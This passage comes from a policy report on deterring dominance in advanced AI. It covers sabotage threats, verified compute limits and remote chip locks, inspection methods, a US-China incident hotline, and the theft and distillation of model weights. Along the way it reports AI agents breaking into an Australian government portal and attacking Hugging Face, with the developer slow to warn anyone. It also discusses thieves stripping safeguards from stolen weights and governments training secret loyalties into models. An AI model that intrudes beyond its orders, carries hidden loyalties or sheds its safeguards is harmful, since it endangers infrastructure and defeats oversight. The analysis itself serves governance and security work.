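MAIM depends on some of these weaknesses lasting, so under it states are meant to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. This conflicts with ordinary security, because the measures that keep Chinese saboteurs out of a company also keep out thieves and terrorists, and a rival may not be able to tell which of them the company was worried about. States could ease the conflict by guarding models closely against theft while leaving data centres above ground. Even then, destroying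 a data centre would not destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere.

### From sabotage to war

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But Iran could do far less harm to the United States than China could. An American or Chinese leader who ordered an attack on a data centre in the other's country would have to consider the risk of nuclear war.

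Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others, and that its rivals are defending themselves. Both descriptions can be true, since a rival that says "stop this project or we will disable it" is making a demand under threat, whatever its motives. A government could also claim self-defence as a pretext for holding back a weaker country's AI industry.

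Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that states could reliably attribute attacks or retaliate for them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because sabotage stops a project even if nobody learns who did it. But they also want states to use early sabotage to signal that a rival has crossed a line, and the rival would learn very little from an anonymous fault in a cooling system. If it guesses wrong about who was responsible, it might retaliate against an uninvolved country.

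### Many states making the threat

The MSADS proposal would have many states make the threat, not only the superpowers. Adding states strengthens the threat if each has the same chance as the single rival above and they act independently. The last column below assumes that each state has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance.

| States ready to act | Project survives | At least one false alarm |
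|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 5% |
| 3 | 20% | 14% |
| 5 | 7% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 40% |

Real states would not act independently. A project that escapes detection by American intelligence might escape Japan's too, especially if Japan relies on American reports. Few states could sabotage a well-guarded data centre, and each would rather let another take the risk of retaliation. The risk of false alarms is harder to dismiss, because one mistaken government is enough to start a war.

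The states could keep most of the benefit by sharing the monitoring but restricting attacks. Ten states could share what they knew, which would raise the chance of detection, and agree that none would act unless most of them found the evidence convincing. They could also respond with the trade penalties proposed for middle powers. But a group that must agree first responds more slowly, and Abecassis fears there will be very little time.

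### Plan A

As with pressure from middle powers, a threat of sabotage works less well on a state that fears its rival will carry on. In the first example, if the state would lose 50 by holding back because the rival might win the race, the penalty needed to deter it rises from 97 to 180. Verified limits address this fear by letting each side see that the other has also stopped.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published the most elaborate recent scheme, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It describes a world that adopts the group's "Plan A", and the group offers this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than it would otherwise have arrived.

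China agrees partly because it shares American fears about losing control and partly because it is behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the text, points out that an enforced tie would benefit the side that is behind. Washington's lead gives it a reason to refuse, unless it fears an uncontrolled race more than it values that lead.

The agreement starts with chips because they are easier to count than ideas. Inspectors from both countries would make sure that the few factories able to make advanced AI chips shipped only to licensed customers. They would then trace the chips already sold, using company records and the high electricity use of large data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters think this would find 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan gives a similar figure, about 99% of the computing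 power relevant to AI.

The two countries would move these chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could enter. Equipment there would show what kind of work the chips were doing, and the auditors would check that nobody had tampered with it. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, up to a capability limit that both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant people and spend years learning how to make more capable models safe.

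A country with ten million chips could still hide 150,000 if 1.5% escaped the count. The forecasters calculate that a secret project of that relative size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The estimate depends on how quickly methods improve. If the computing power needed to train a given model halved every year, after about six years the hidden chips could do what all ten million could do at the start. The open projects would have advanced too, but the agreement's margin for error would keep shrinking. This is one reason the plan aims to finish within a decade or two.

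Under research transparency, AI companies would publish their research so that none could hide a breakthrough that made a small number of chips dangerous. Counting chips would miss such a breakthrough. Outsiders could also look for signs that a government had trained a secret loyalty into a model. Publication makes the open projects easier to trust, but a secret project could read the same papers and become somewhat more capable. Transparency therefore works best if inspectors can see nearly all the chips.

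Other countries would have little say. Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Such an agreement could stop either superpower from dominating the other, and so protect everyone else from a single dominant state. But the two could still jointly pressure a third country, which would then have no rival supplier to turn to.

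### Power over each other's data centres

If the agreement collapsed after several years, each side would own far more chips than it had at the start, and a country free to use them all at once might advance suddenly. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that this stored-up computing power could set off a rapid intelligence explosion in a world that would otherwise have avoided one.

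The plan's remedy is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China found that the United States had broken the agreement, it would destroy the American data centres and stop sending the messages. The United States could do the same to China.

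A lock of this kind could work like a licence that has to be renewed every day. China would send messages signed with a secret code, and an American chip would check each signature before running for another day. If the messages stopped, the chip would shut down. China could therefore disable American chips without launching anything, and a surprise attack that paralysed its government would also stop the messages. Neither side could gain much by striking first unless it could remove the locks.

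This is the same threat as MAIM's, but it is far more likely to succeed. In the last row of the earlier table, inspectors detect 95% of breaches and the rival disables the project in 95% of those cases. The project survives only about one time in ten, and a further penalty of 10 is enough to deter a breach. Neither government would have to threaten a wider war, because losing the data centres would be a large enough penalty.

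If the lock's licence lasts an hour, it stops a cheat quickly, but a damaged cable that prevented renewal could also shut down hospitals that run on the same chips. A month-long licence would reduce that risk but let a cheat keep using its chips for up to a month. A thief who stole the secret code could keep a country's chips running after its rival had tried to stop them. An engineer with enough time alone with a chip might also remove the lock, so inspectors would have to guard the hardware for as long as the agreement lasted.

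Either government could also withhold the messages to win a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. The other could do the same, which would restrain both as long as they depended on their chips about equally. But if one country ran its economy on the chips and the other kept older systems in reserve, the second would have a powerful means of coercing the first. Mongolia and Canada would be in danger too, since each would host the most valuable military target of a much stronger state.

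Somebody must also decide whether a country has cheated. A missing shipment of chips could be a clerical error or the start of a secret project, and a wrong guess would have enormous consequences. The governments could reduce this danger by agreeing to take smaller steps first, such as making a surprise inspection or suspending work at the suspected data centre for a week.

### MIRI's stricter draft

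The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 also rests on a coalition led by the United States and China, but it would stop dangerous progress instead of managing its speed. People could keep using current AI systems, but training much stronger ones would be illegal until researchers knew how to do it safely.

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requires monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. By common estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 20 times the upper limit in 2022. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to be in a monitored facility.

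The threshold is as low as sixteen chips because larger groups could reach the upper limit on training much faster. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and typically achieves about 40% of that in training, so sixteen would need about five years to reach the limit, while a thousand would need about a month. Small groups of chips can therefore go unwatched for now, although better training methods would slowly make them more dangerous.

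| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI | Continues under a rising limit | Stops until it can continue safely |
| What the limit measures | A model's abilities | Computing used in training |
| Research | Published | Dangerous kinds banned |
| Chips | In data centres open to the rival | Tracked, with larger groups monitored |
| Last resort against a breach | Destroying the offender's data centres | Cyber or military action against the facility |

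The limits on training are easier to check than Plan A's limits on ability, because inspectors can count operations but must test a model to learn what it can do. The research ban is much harder to check. A mathematician can find a more efficient training method on a whiteboard, and a government would have to watch its scientists closely to learn of it. The draft acknowledges that its proposal creates some risk of authoritarian abuse and gives up both the American lead and useful AI systems, but it considers the race more dangerous.

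MIRI's draft would remove more of the means of coercion than Plan A would, because it would bar states from training models far beyond today's. But today's models would remain, so the cyberattacks and cut-offs that governments already fear would still be possible.

### What inspectors could check

Some methods of verifying limits on AI projects already work. Satellites can find large data centres, electricity records can indicate how heavily they are being used, and factories and sellers keep records of their chips. Inspectors can also count the chips on site. None of these methods shows whether the chips are being used to train a new model, answer customers or design missiles.

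*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. Checking how data centres develop and run AI would take major investment, but the report considers it possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

One scheme in the report combines special-purpose devices inside each data centre with a separate data centre that both countries trust. The devices could record the chips' work in a sealed form that the owner could not later change. Inspectors would choose some records at random, and the trusted data centre would repeat the recorded work and report only whether the results matched. Neither country would have to show the other its models.

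If a country falsified 1% of its records and inspectors reran the calculations behind 300 records chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. But AI chips round off numbers and can add them in a different order each time, so even an accurately recorded calculation may give a slightly different result when rerun. Engineers would have to remove these differences or learn to tell them from cheating. They would also need a reliable way to check the chips for secret functions.

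| Question | Method | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the large data centres? | Satellites and electricity records | Exists |
| Who bought the chips? | Sales records and inspections | Exists, but misses smuggled chips |
| Is a chip still where its owner says? | Location checks built into the chip or its software | Early |
| What are the chips doing? | Sealed records and repeated calculations | Needs equipment and testing |
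| Is anyone doing secret research on a few chips? | Informers and espionage | Uncertain, and likely to remain so |

Rodriguez and Cox estimate that Plan A's hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. That would be a small expense for two governments afraid of war, and time is the greater difficulty. The forecasters expect the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare, and in 2026 the American think tank IFP was still recommending that government and industry build places to test it, along with a first fully verifiable data centre. IFP also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's consent.

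Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will not work on verification without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. They have a point, since neither superpower has much reason to open its data centres while it feels safe. But the same threat gives each of them a reason to hide its most important project, and an inspector's map of the other side's data centres would also identify targets for sabotage.

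### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have done far less than either proposal calls for. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence" for AI.

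Neither text limits what either country may build. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

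In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. He said the dialogue was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that the countries' interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

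Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

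The new understanding covers more than the agreement of November 2024, in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, because it also applies to other major military action. But it rests on an American official's account in a television interview, whereas both governments published the earlier agreement. Trump called at least minimal safeguards a good thing, then told reporters that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

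Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. At the summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

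### What a hotline can prevent

A channel for incidents is most useful when one government might mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders. The OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government portal makes such an incident easy to imagine.

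Suppose China finds an American agent inside its electricity network and thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington sent it. If the intrusion was deliberate, failing to respond would invite more intrusions and do China 60 units of harm. If it was an accident, retaliating would start a needless conflict and do China 40 units of harm. The expected harm is 30 from doing nothing and 20 from retaliating, so China retaliates. If a call from Washington lowers China's estimate that the intrusion was deliberate to 20%, the expected harm is 12 from doing nothing and 32 from retaliating, so China waits.

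On the call, American officials would have to offer more than a denial, because a guilty government would deny responsibility too. They could stop the agent while Chinese officials watched, hand over its instructions and activity records, and help repair the damage. But they could do this only if they knew about the agent themselves. In the Australian case, OpenAI took 83 days to warn anyone. A hotline between governments would therefore need rules requiring companies to report such incidents to their own government within hours.

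A crisis line also needs someone with authority to answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented before the Shenzhen meeting, asked who would be at each end of the new line and whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash. The accounts of the meeting do not include an answer to either question.

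A hotline can help correct mistakes, but it does not deter deliberate coercion. If Washington threatens to cut off a country's access to AI models unless it changes a tariff, or Beijing threatens its power stations, a hotline neither makes the threat less likely to succeed nor increases the penalty for making it. Keeping people in charge of military decisions has the same limit. It can help prevent a machine from causing a blackout by accident, but a person can still order one.

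## How copying and theft of models change deterrence

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model too. Copying can therefore spread a capability that the arrangements described so far treat as belonging to one state. In 2026 American officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale, while Chinese developers gave away models about as capable as the best private ones of a few months earlier. A state that hopes to coerce others with AI may have less time to use its lead than it expects, and its targets may soon face several states with similar tools.

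### What a copier gets

A thief who steals a missile leaves its owner with one fewer. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same fact when they measure a country's plutonium and look for a shortfall. Copying a model leaves no shortfall because the owner still has a working file, and the thief can make more copies at almost no cost. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers in the file), stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive that no satellite can find.

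The thief also avoids most of the development cost. A leading closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the original model with all its abilities. In distillation, the copier puts many questions to a stronger model and trains a new model on the answers, which gives the new model only part of the stronger one's ability. Companies routinely distill their own models, but disputes arise when they distill a competitor's without permission. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back.

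| | Theft of weights | Distillation | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | The original model | A new model with some of its abilities | The released model |
| Does the developer agree? | No | Often not | Yes |
| What the copier needs chips for | Running the model | Training and running the new one | Running the model |
| What the developer can do once it knows | Protect its next model | Block the accounts | Nothing about the copies already made |

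### How well developers guard their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the usual standard for judging security. It sorts defences into five levels by the attackers they would probably stop. It also identifies 38 distinct lines of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

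| Security level | Attackers the defences would probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) explains that at Level 5, a developer would have to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, let staff reach them only from rooms built for classified work, and vet every piece of hardware that handles them. A company that sells a model to millions of people over the internet could hardly work this way. A government that kept a model for its own use could come much closer, so the models best suited to coercion may also be the hardest to steal.

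On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the claim. If the claim is right, both companies have some protection against criminals but probably could not keep out a determined intelligence service.

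According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a model leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice, and a government that had stolen one would have good reason to keep it secret.

### The accusations of distillation

The public evidence of copying concerns distillation. Defense One (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many accounts could pass for ordinary customers. The same month, OpenAI told members of a congressional committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

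The White House also made this charge on 23 April, in a memo to federal agencies. Its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused actors based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the claims "entirely baseless" the next day, AFP's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026) reports.

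In July Kratsios made a more specific accusation, saying the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, a powerful model it had just released (Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026)). China's commerce ministry replied that the United States had no evidence. It also claimed that many American companies distil Chinese models, and pointed to the very short interval between the release of American and Chinese models (Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026)).

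The point about timing is somewhat persuasive. Because of the American suspension in June, the public had access to Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That is little time to collect answers and train on them, although a developer can add such training late in a model's development.

K3's uneven abilities may also be a sign of distillation. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model's hacking skills. On 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the gap. Anthropic's safeguards block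 advanced hacking requests, so anyone training on its public model's answers would collect few examples of the skill.

That explanation fits the results, but so does the simpler explanation that Moonshot put less effort into hacking than into general programming. If the distillation explanation is right, safeguards protect a lead as well as preventing misuse, because they keep the abilities most useful for cyber coercion out of the answers a copier can collect. They do not protect the lead if the weights are stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many safeguards are part of the weights or closely tied to them, and that a thief could remove them.

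So far, the US response mainly targets those who copy models. In April, a House committee approved a bill that would require the government to list those responsible for extracting American models and would authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Sanctions might deter a company that sells abroad, but they would matter much less to an intelligence service that wanted the model for its own government.

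### How far free models lag

A state can obtain a good model without theft by downloading an open one. Several groups have measured how far open models trail the best closed ones.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
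| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

On an index combining many tests, the research institute Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier on short hacking exercises, and matched one released nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

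These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on published tests with results on tests that developers could not have seen, and argues that published tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. UK AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

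K3, an open model, gives an early indication of how far open models trail closed ones. It completed The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

How much a lag in months matters also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If the length of hacking task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a rival six months behind is limited to tasks about 2.4 times shorter than the leader's. If AI-run research ever cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would limit the rival to tasks 64 times shorter.

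### Running a copy takes chips

A thief who has a model's weights still needs enough chips, called accelerators, to hold the whole model in their combined memory and run it. Eight accelerators with 141 gigabytes each hold 1,128 gigabytes, enough for one copy of the trillion-parameter model and a little working space. At that rate, a thief with 8,000 accelerators can run about 1,000 copies, while an owner with 800,000 can run about 100,000.

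| | Thief | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8,000 | 800,000 |
| Copies running at once | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Copies per target, if attacking 500 networks | 2 | 200 |

Some real models are much larger. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone would nearly fill 20 of these chips, so a user might run each copy on three eight-chip servers. At that rate, 8,000 chips would run only 333 copies. Storing each parameter in less than a byte would reduce the number of chips needed, usually with some loss of quality. A single copy can also serve many users at once, so the number of copies is a better guide to relative strength than to how many tasks a state can run.

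A thief's shortage of chips matters more for some purposes than for others. Two copies of a reliable model may be enough to attack a network. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, two independent attempts have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once, and the owner's 200 attempts add little. If the chance is only 10% per attempt, as K3's record on The Last Ones would suggest, two attempts have a 19% chance of at least one success, while 200 are almost certain to produce one. Real attempts are not independent, and failed ones may alert the defenders, but a state with few chips clearly gains more from a reliable stolen model than from a weaker free one.

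Individual attacks are also cheap. UK AISI estimates that a long attempt to attack one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' listed prices. A government with one modest data centre could therefore threaten a neighbour's hospitals and ports.

Military research needs far more copies of a model. If each copy did the work of one engineer, the thief would have the equivalent of one large laboratory and the owner a hundred. The owner could still pull ahead in missile defence, drones or the next generation of AI, the areas that could give it a decisive strategic advantage. American officials evidently regard chips as a separate obstacle for their rivals. When Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation, he also accused it of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand (Quartz, 2026).

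Atomic espionage is a precedent for the theft of AI models. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb project, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviets had the design by the end of the war, but they still needed uranium, reactors and plants to separate plutonium, and did not test a close copy until August 1949. Espionage probably saved them a year or two. A state that steals an AI model similarly needs chips to run it, but a rival such as China already has a great many.

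The equipment needed to run a model of any given ability also gets cheaper over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A state that cannot run today's best model may be able to run an equally capable one next year on much cheaper equipment, though by then the owner of today's best model should have a better one.

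### Weaker leaders and new coercers

Copying does the most to weaken a threat to withdraw AI models, because it gives the target a substitute. Theft may help even a state that would never admit to it, since a government with a secret copy of the best model could keep its essential ministries running through a cut-off if it had the necessary chips.

The same copies also give more states the means to attack. Epoch AI reports that, for about $1,000 per release, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. Two years earlier, only a few governments and criminal groups could have done this quickly.

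The danger from additional coercers can outweigh the benefit of a weaker leader. If two states can mount a serious cyberattack and each has a 3% chance per year of using it to coerce a particular country, that country faces about a 6% chance of coercion each year. If 20 states can do so, the chance is about 46%. But most of the additional states would be easier to deter. A coalition that could do little harm to the United States could ruin a small state by closing its members' markets to that state, and an alliance would have less reason to fear the small state's retaliation. Threats of punishment would therefore work better against these states than against a superpower, as long as the victim can identify its attacker.

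Copying also helps some defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open models to investigate because the safeguards on Claude models had wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A national cyber agency in the same position would need a model it controlled.

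### Knowing the model but not the attacker

If only one state has a model, signs of that model in an attack point to that state. Once others have copied it, the same signs may lead investigators to the wrong country. An attack on Poland's railways that looks like the work of an American model might come from the US government, a thief, or anyone who bought a copy from the thief.

Allies need stronger evidence when there are more suspects. If they will punish a state only when they are at least 80% sure of its guilt, then with two equally likely suspects they need evidence at least four times as likely to appear if that state is guilty as if it is innocent. With ten equally likely suspects, the evidence must be at least 36 times as likely. An alliance that struggles to agree on the guilt of a single suspect would find it even harder to agree on one of ten.

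Reporting the theft of a model would warn other countries and protect its owner from being blamed for the thief's attacks, but it would also reveal the owner's poor security. The owner could later attack with its own copy and blame the thief, so other states would have to decide whether to believe it. The owner's account would be more believable if it reported the theft promptly, before anyone had attacked with the stolen copy, and let outsiders examine the evidence.

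### Sabotage, limits and promises

Copying weakens MAIM, the proposed standoff in which rivals threaten to disable one another's AI projects, because once a model exists, its owner can store copies outside the data centre under attack. If the owner of the trillion-parameter model lost 90% of its 800,000 chips, it could still run 10,000 copies, ten times as many as the thief.

An attacker would therefore have to act early, when it is least sure what the project will produce, or destroy enough chips to make any surviving copy of the model much less useful. This favours controls on chips over controls on models. Inspectors can count chips, but they could not prove that a country had deleted every copy of a model. Chips deposited abroad as a guarantee of good behaviour also keep most of their value for that purpose, because a state cannot copy them as it can copy a model.

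Theft does more to undermine a promise built into a model. If a thief stole an American military model, removed its refusal to attack other countries and used it against them, the United States would have kept its promise, but those countries would be no safer.

Inspectors might learn something worth stealing. The sealed records proposed for inspections could keep them away from the weights, which are a single file. Methods are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of it. A rival that had stolen a model and then learned how its developers were improving it would be much better placed to build the next one.

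Inspections can expose research secrets, and the leading state has more to lose from this than a state that is behind. It might reasonably admit inspectors to its data centres but not to its research offices, and then its rival could not check whether it was obeying a ban on research. Publishing the research would leave no secret for inspections to expose, but the leading state would also give up part of its lead.

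### Giving allies the weights or a connection

An alliance that shares AI defences must decide whether to give each member its own copy of the model or access to one that the provider runs. A member with its own copy could adapt it to its needs and keep using it if cut off from the provider. If members connect to the provider's model instead, the provider can watch for misuse and replace a faulty model at once.

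Each additional copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target. If each holder had an independent 2% chance per year of losing the weights, the provider alone would face a 2% risk. If it shared them with 15 allies, the number of countries that had access to Mythos before the suspension, the chance of at least one theft would be about 28%. If one of those allies had a 10% chance instead, the total would rise to about 34%. The provider cannot fix this by improving its own security, because a thief will choose the weakest holder.

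The US government is also wary of depending on a connection that someone else controls. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that requires companies to get the government's approval before they disable or alter an AI system that American forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The allies have the same reason to worry about Washington, but they cannot give orders to American companies.

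Sharing an older model would avoid much of this dilemma. If open models already match the closed models of six or seven months ago, a thief who stole a model of that age from an ally would gain little that was not already free to download. The older model would be good enough to keep the ally's payments, hospital records and routine network defence running, and the ally could connect to the newest model for harder work. If the provider cut off that connection, the ally would lose quality but could still run these services. The provider would still need to test the older model before sharing it, since it might have a dangerous skill that open models lack.

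Better hardware might eventually make it possible to run a new model in an allied country without anyone being able to copy it. *AI Security Priorities* proposes chips or devices that would physically protect the weights, even in places where present safeguards are too weak. This would help the provider more than the ally if the device also needed the provider's permission to run. The ally would be safe from a cut-off only if the device kept working when the connection was lost and the provider accepted that it could not take the model back.

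### Whether theft rules out a lasting monopoly

Theft might prevent any state from keeping a decisive lead for long. Every major intelligence service would want the weights of a model that could let its owner dominate the world, and would need to steal them only once. If the chance of a theft were 30% a year, the owner would have only about a 17% chance of keeping its models secret for five years.

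One reason to doubt this is a shortage of chips, since the thief in the earlier example had a hundredth of the owner's capacity. Another is that a thief gets only the model that existed on the day of the theft. Suppose a rival steals the leader's best model once a year and needs a month to get it running. Each copy is one month old when the rival starts using it and 13 months old when the next copy replaces it, so the rival is seven months behind on average. The rival could tolerate that gap if progress were slow, but during very rapid AI-run research, the leader could build several generations of better models between thefts.

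Security may also improve, because the June memorandum orders American agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, and developers have their own reason to protect valuable weights. If better defences cut the annual chance of theft to 5%, the owner's chance of going five years without a theft would rise to 77%. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years, and attackers will have better AI too. Over the next few years, a determined state that tries to steal a model seems more likely to succeed than to fail.

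Copying makes it unlikely that one state could remain the only one with a given model. The leading state could still gain a monopoly of power, depending on how many chips it had and how quickly it could use its latest models before rivals caught up. China has many chips and skilled researchers, so it could use a stolen model to become a serious counterweight. A country with a few thousand chips could use the same model as a weapon, or as a reserve in case it lost access to foreign models, but it would not be a match for the United States.

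A leading state that expects to lose its advantage to theft soon also has a reason to use it now. The expected theft works like the penalty a in the first section's inequality, because the state suffers it even if it holds back.

The effect on a frightened rival is the opposite. The rival in that section expected to lose 50 by waiting and 40 by sabotaging the leader's data centres, so it attacked. If it had a 30% chance of stealing the model in time to protect itself, its expected loss from waiting would fall to 35, and it would wait. If the leader then improved its security and cut that chance to 10%, the expected loss from waiting would rise to 45 and the rival would attack again. Better security would still keep the model from criminals and new coercers, but the leader would have to do more to persuade its strongest rival that waiting was safe.

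## How these arrangements have been tested

No state has yet had a decisive lead in AI, so nobody knows how well any of these arrangements would work against a state that did. Researchers have to rely instead on the record of past military treaties, exercises in which people or AI models play governments, game-theoretic models, and future scenarios. Only the treaty record shows what real governments did when war was at stake, and nearly all of it predates AI.

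### Two centuries of military pacts

Many statistical studies of alliances use a dataset called ATOP (Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions), which records what military agreements signed between 1815 and 2018 committed their members to do. Researchers typically list pairs of countries year by year and note whether one started a militarised dispute with the other by threatening, displaying or using armed force. They then check whether disputes were rarer when a third country had promised to help the target, after allowing for factors such as distance and military power.

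Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, argued that a pact matters because potential attackers learn from it who is likely to join the fight. In the first section's inequality, this changes the attacker's estimate of r, the chance of a response. In her data, which covered 1816 to 1944, states started fewer disputes with countries that had defence pacts. They started more when a third country had promised to join them in an attack or had signed a neutrality pact promising to stay out of their war. In August 1939, for example, the Soviet Union promised Germany not to support any power fighting it, and Germany invaded Poland nine days later.

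The neutrality result points to a risk in bargains for access to AI. If an ally secured access to American models by promising never to join sanctions against the United States, it would be safer from a cut-off, but Washington could more easily coerce everyone else.

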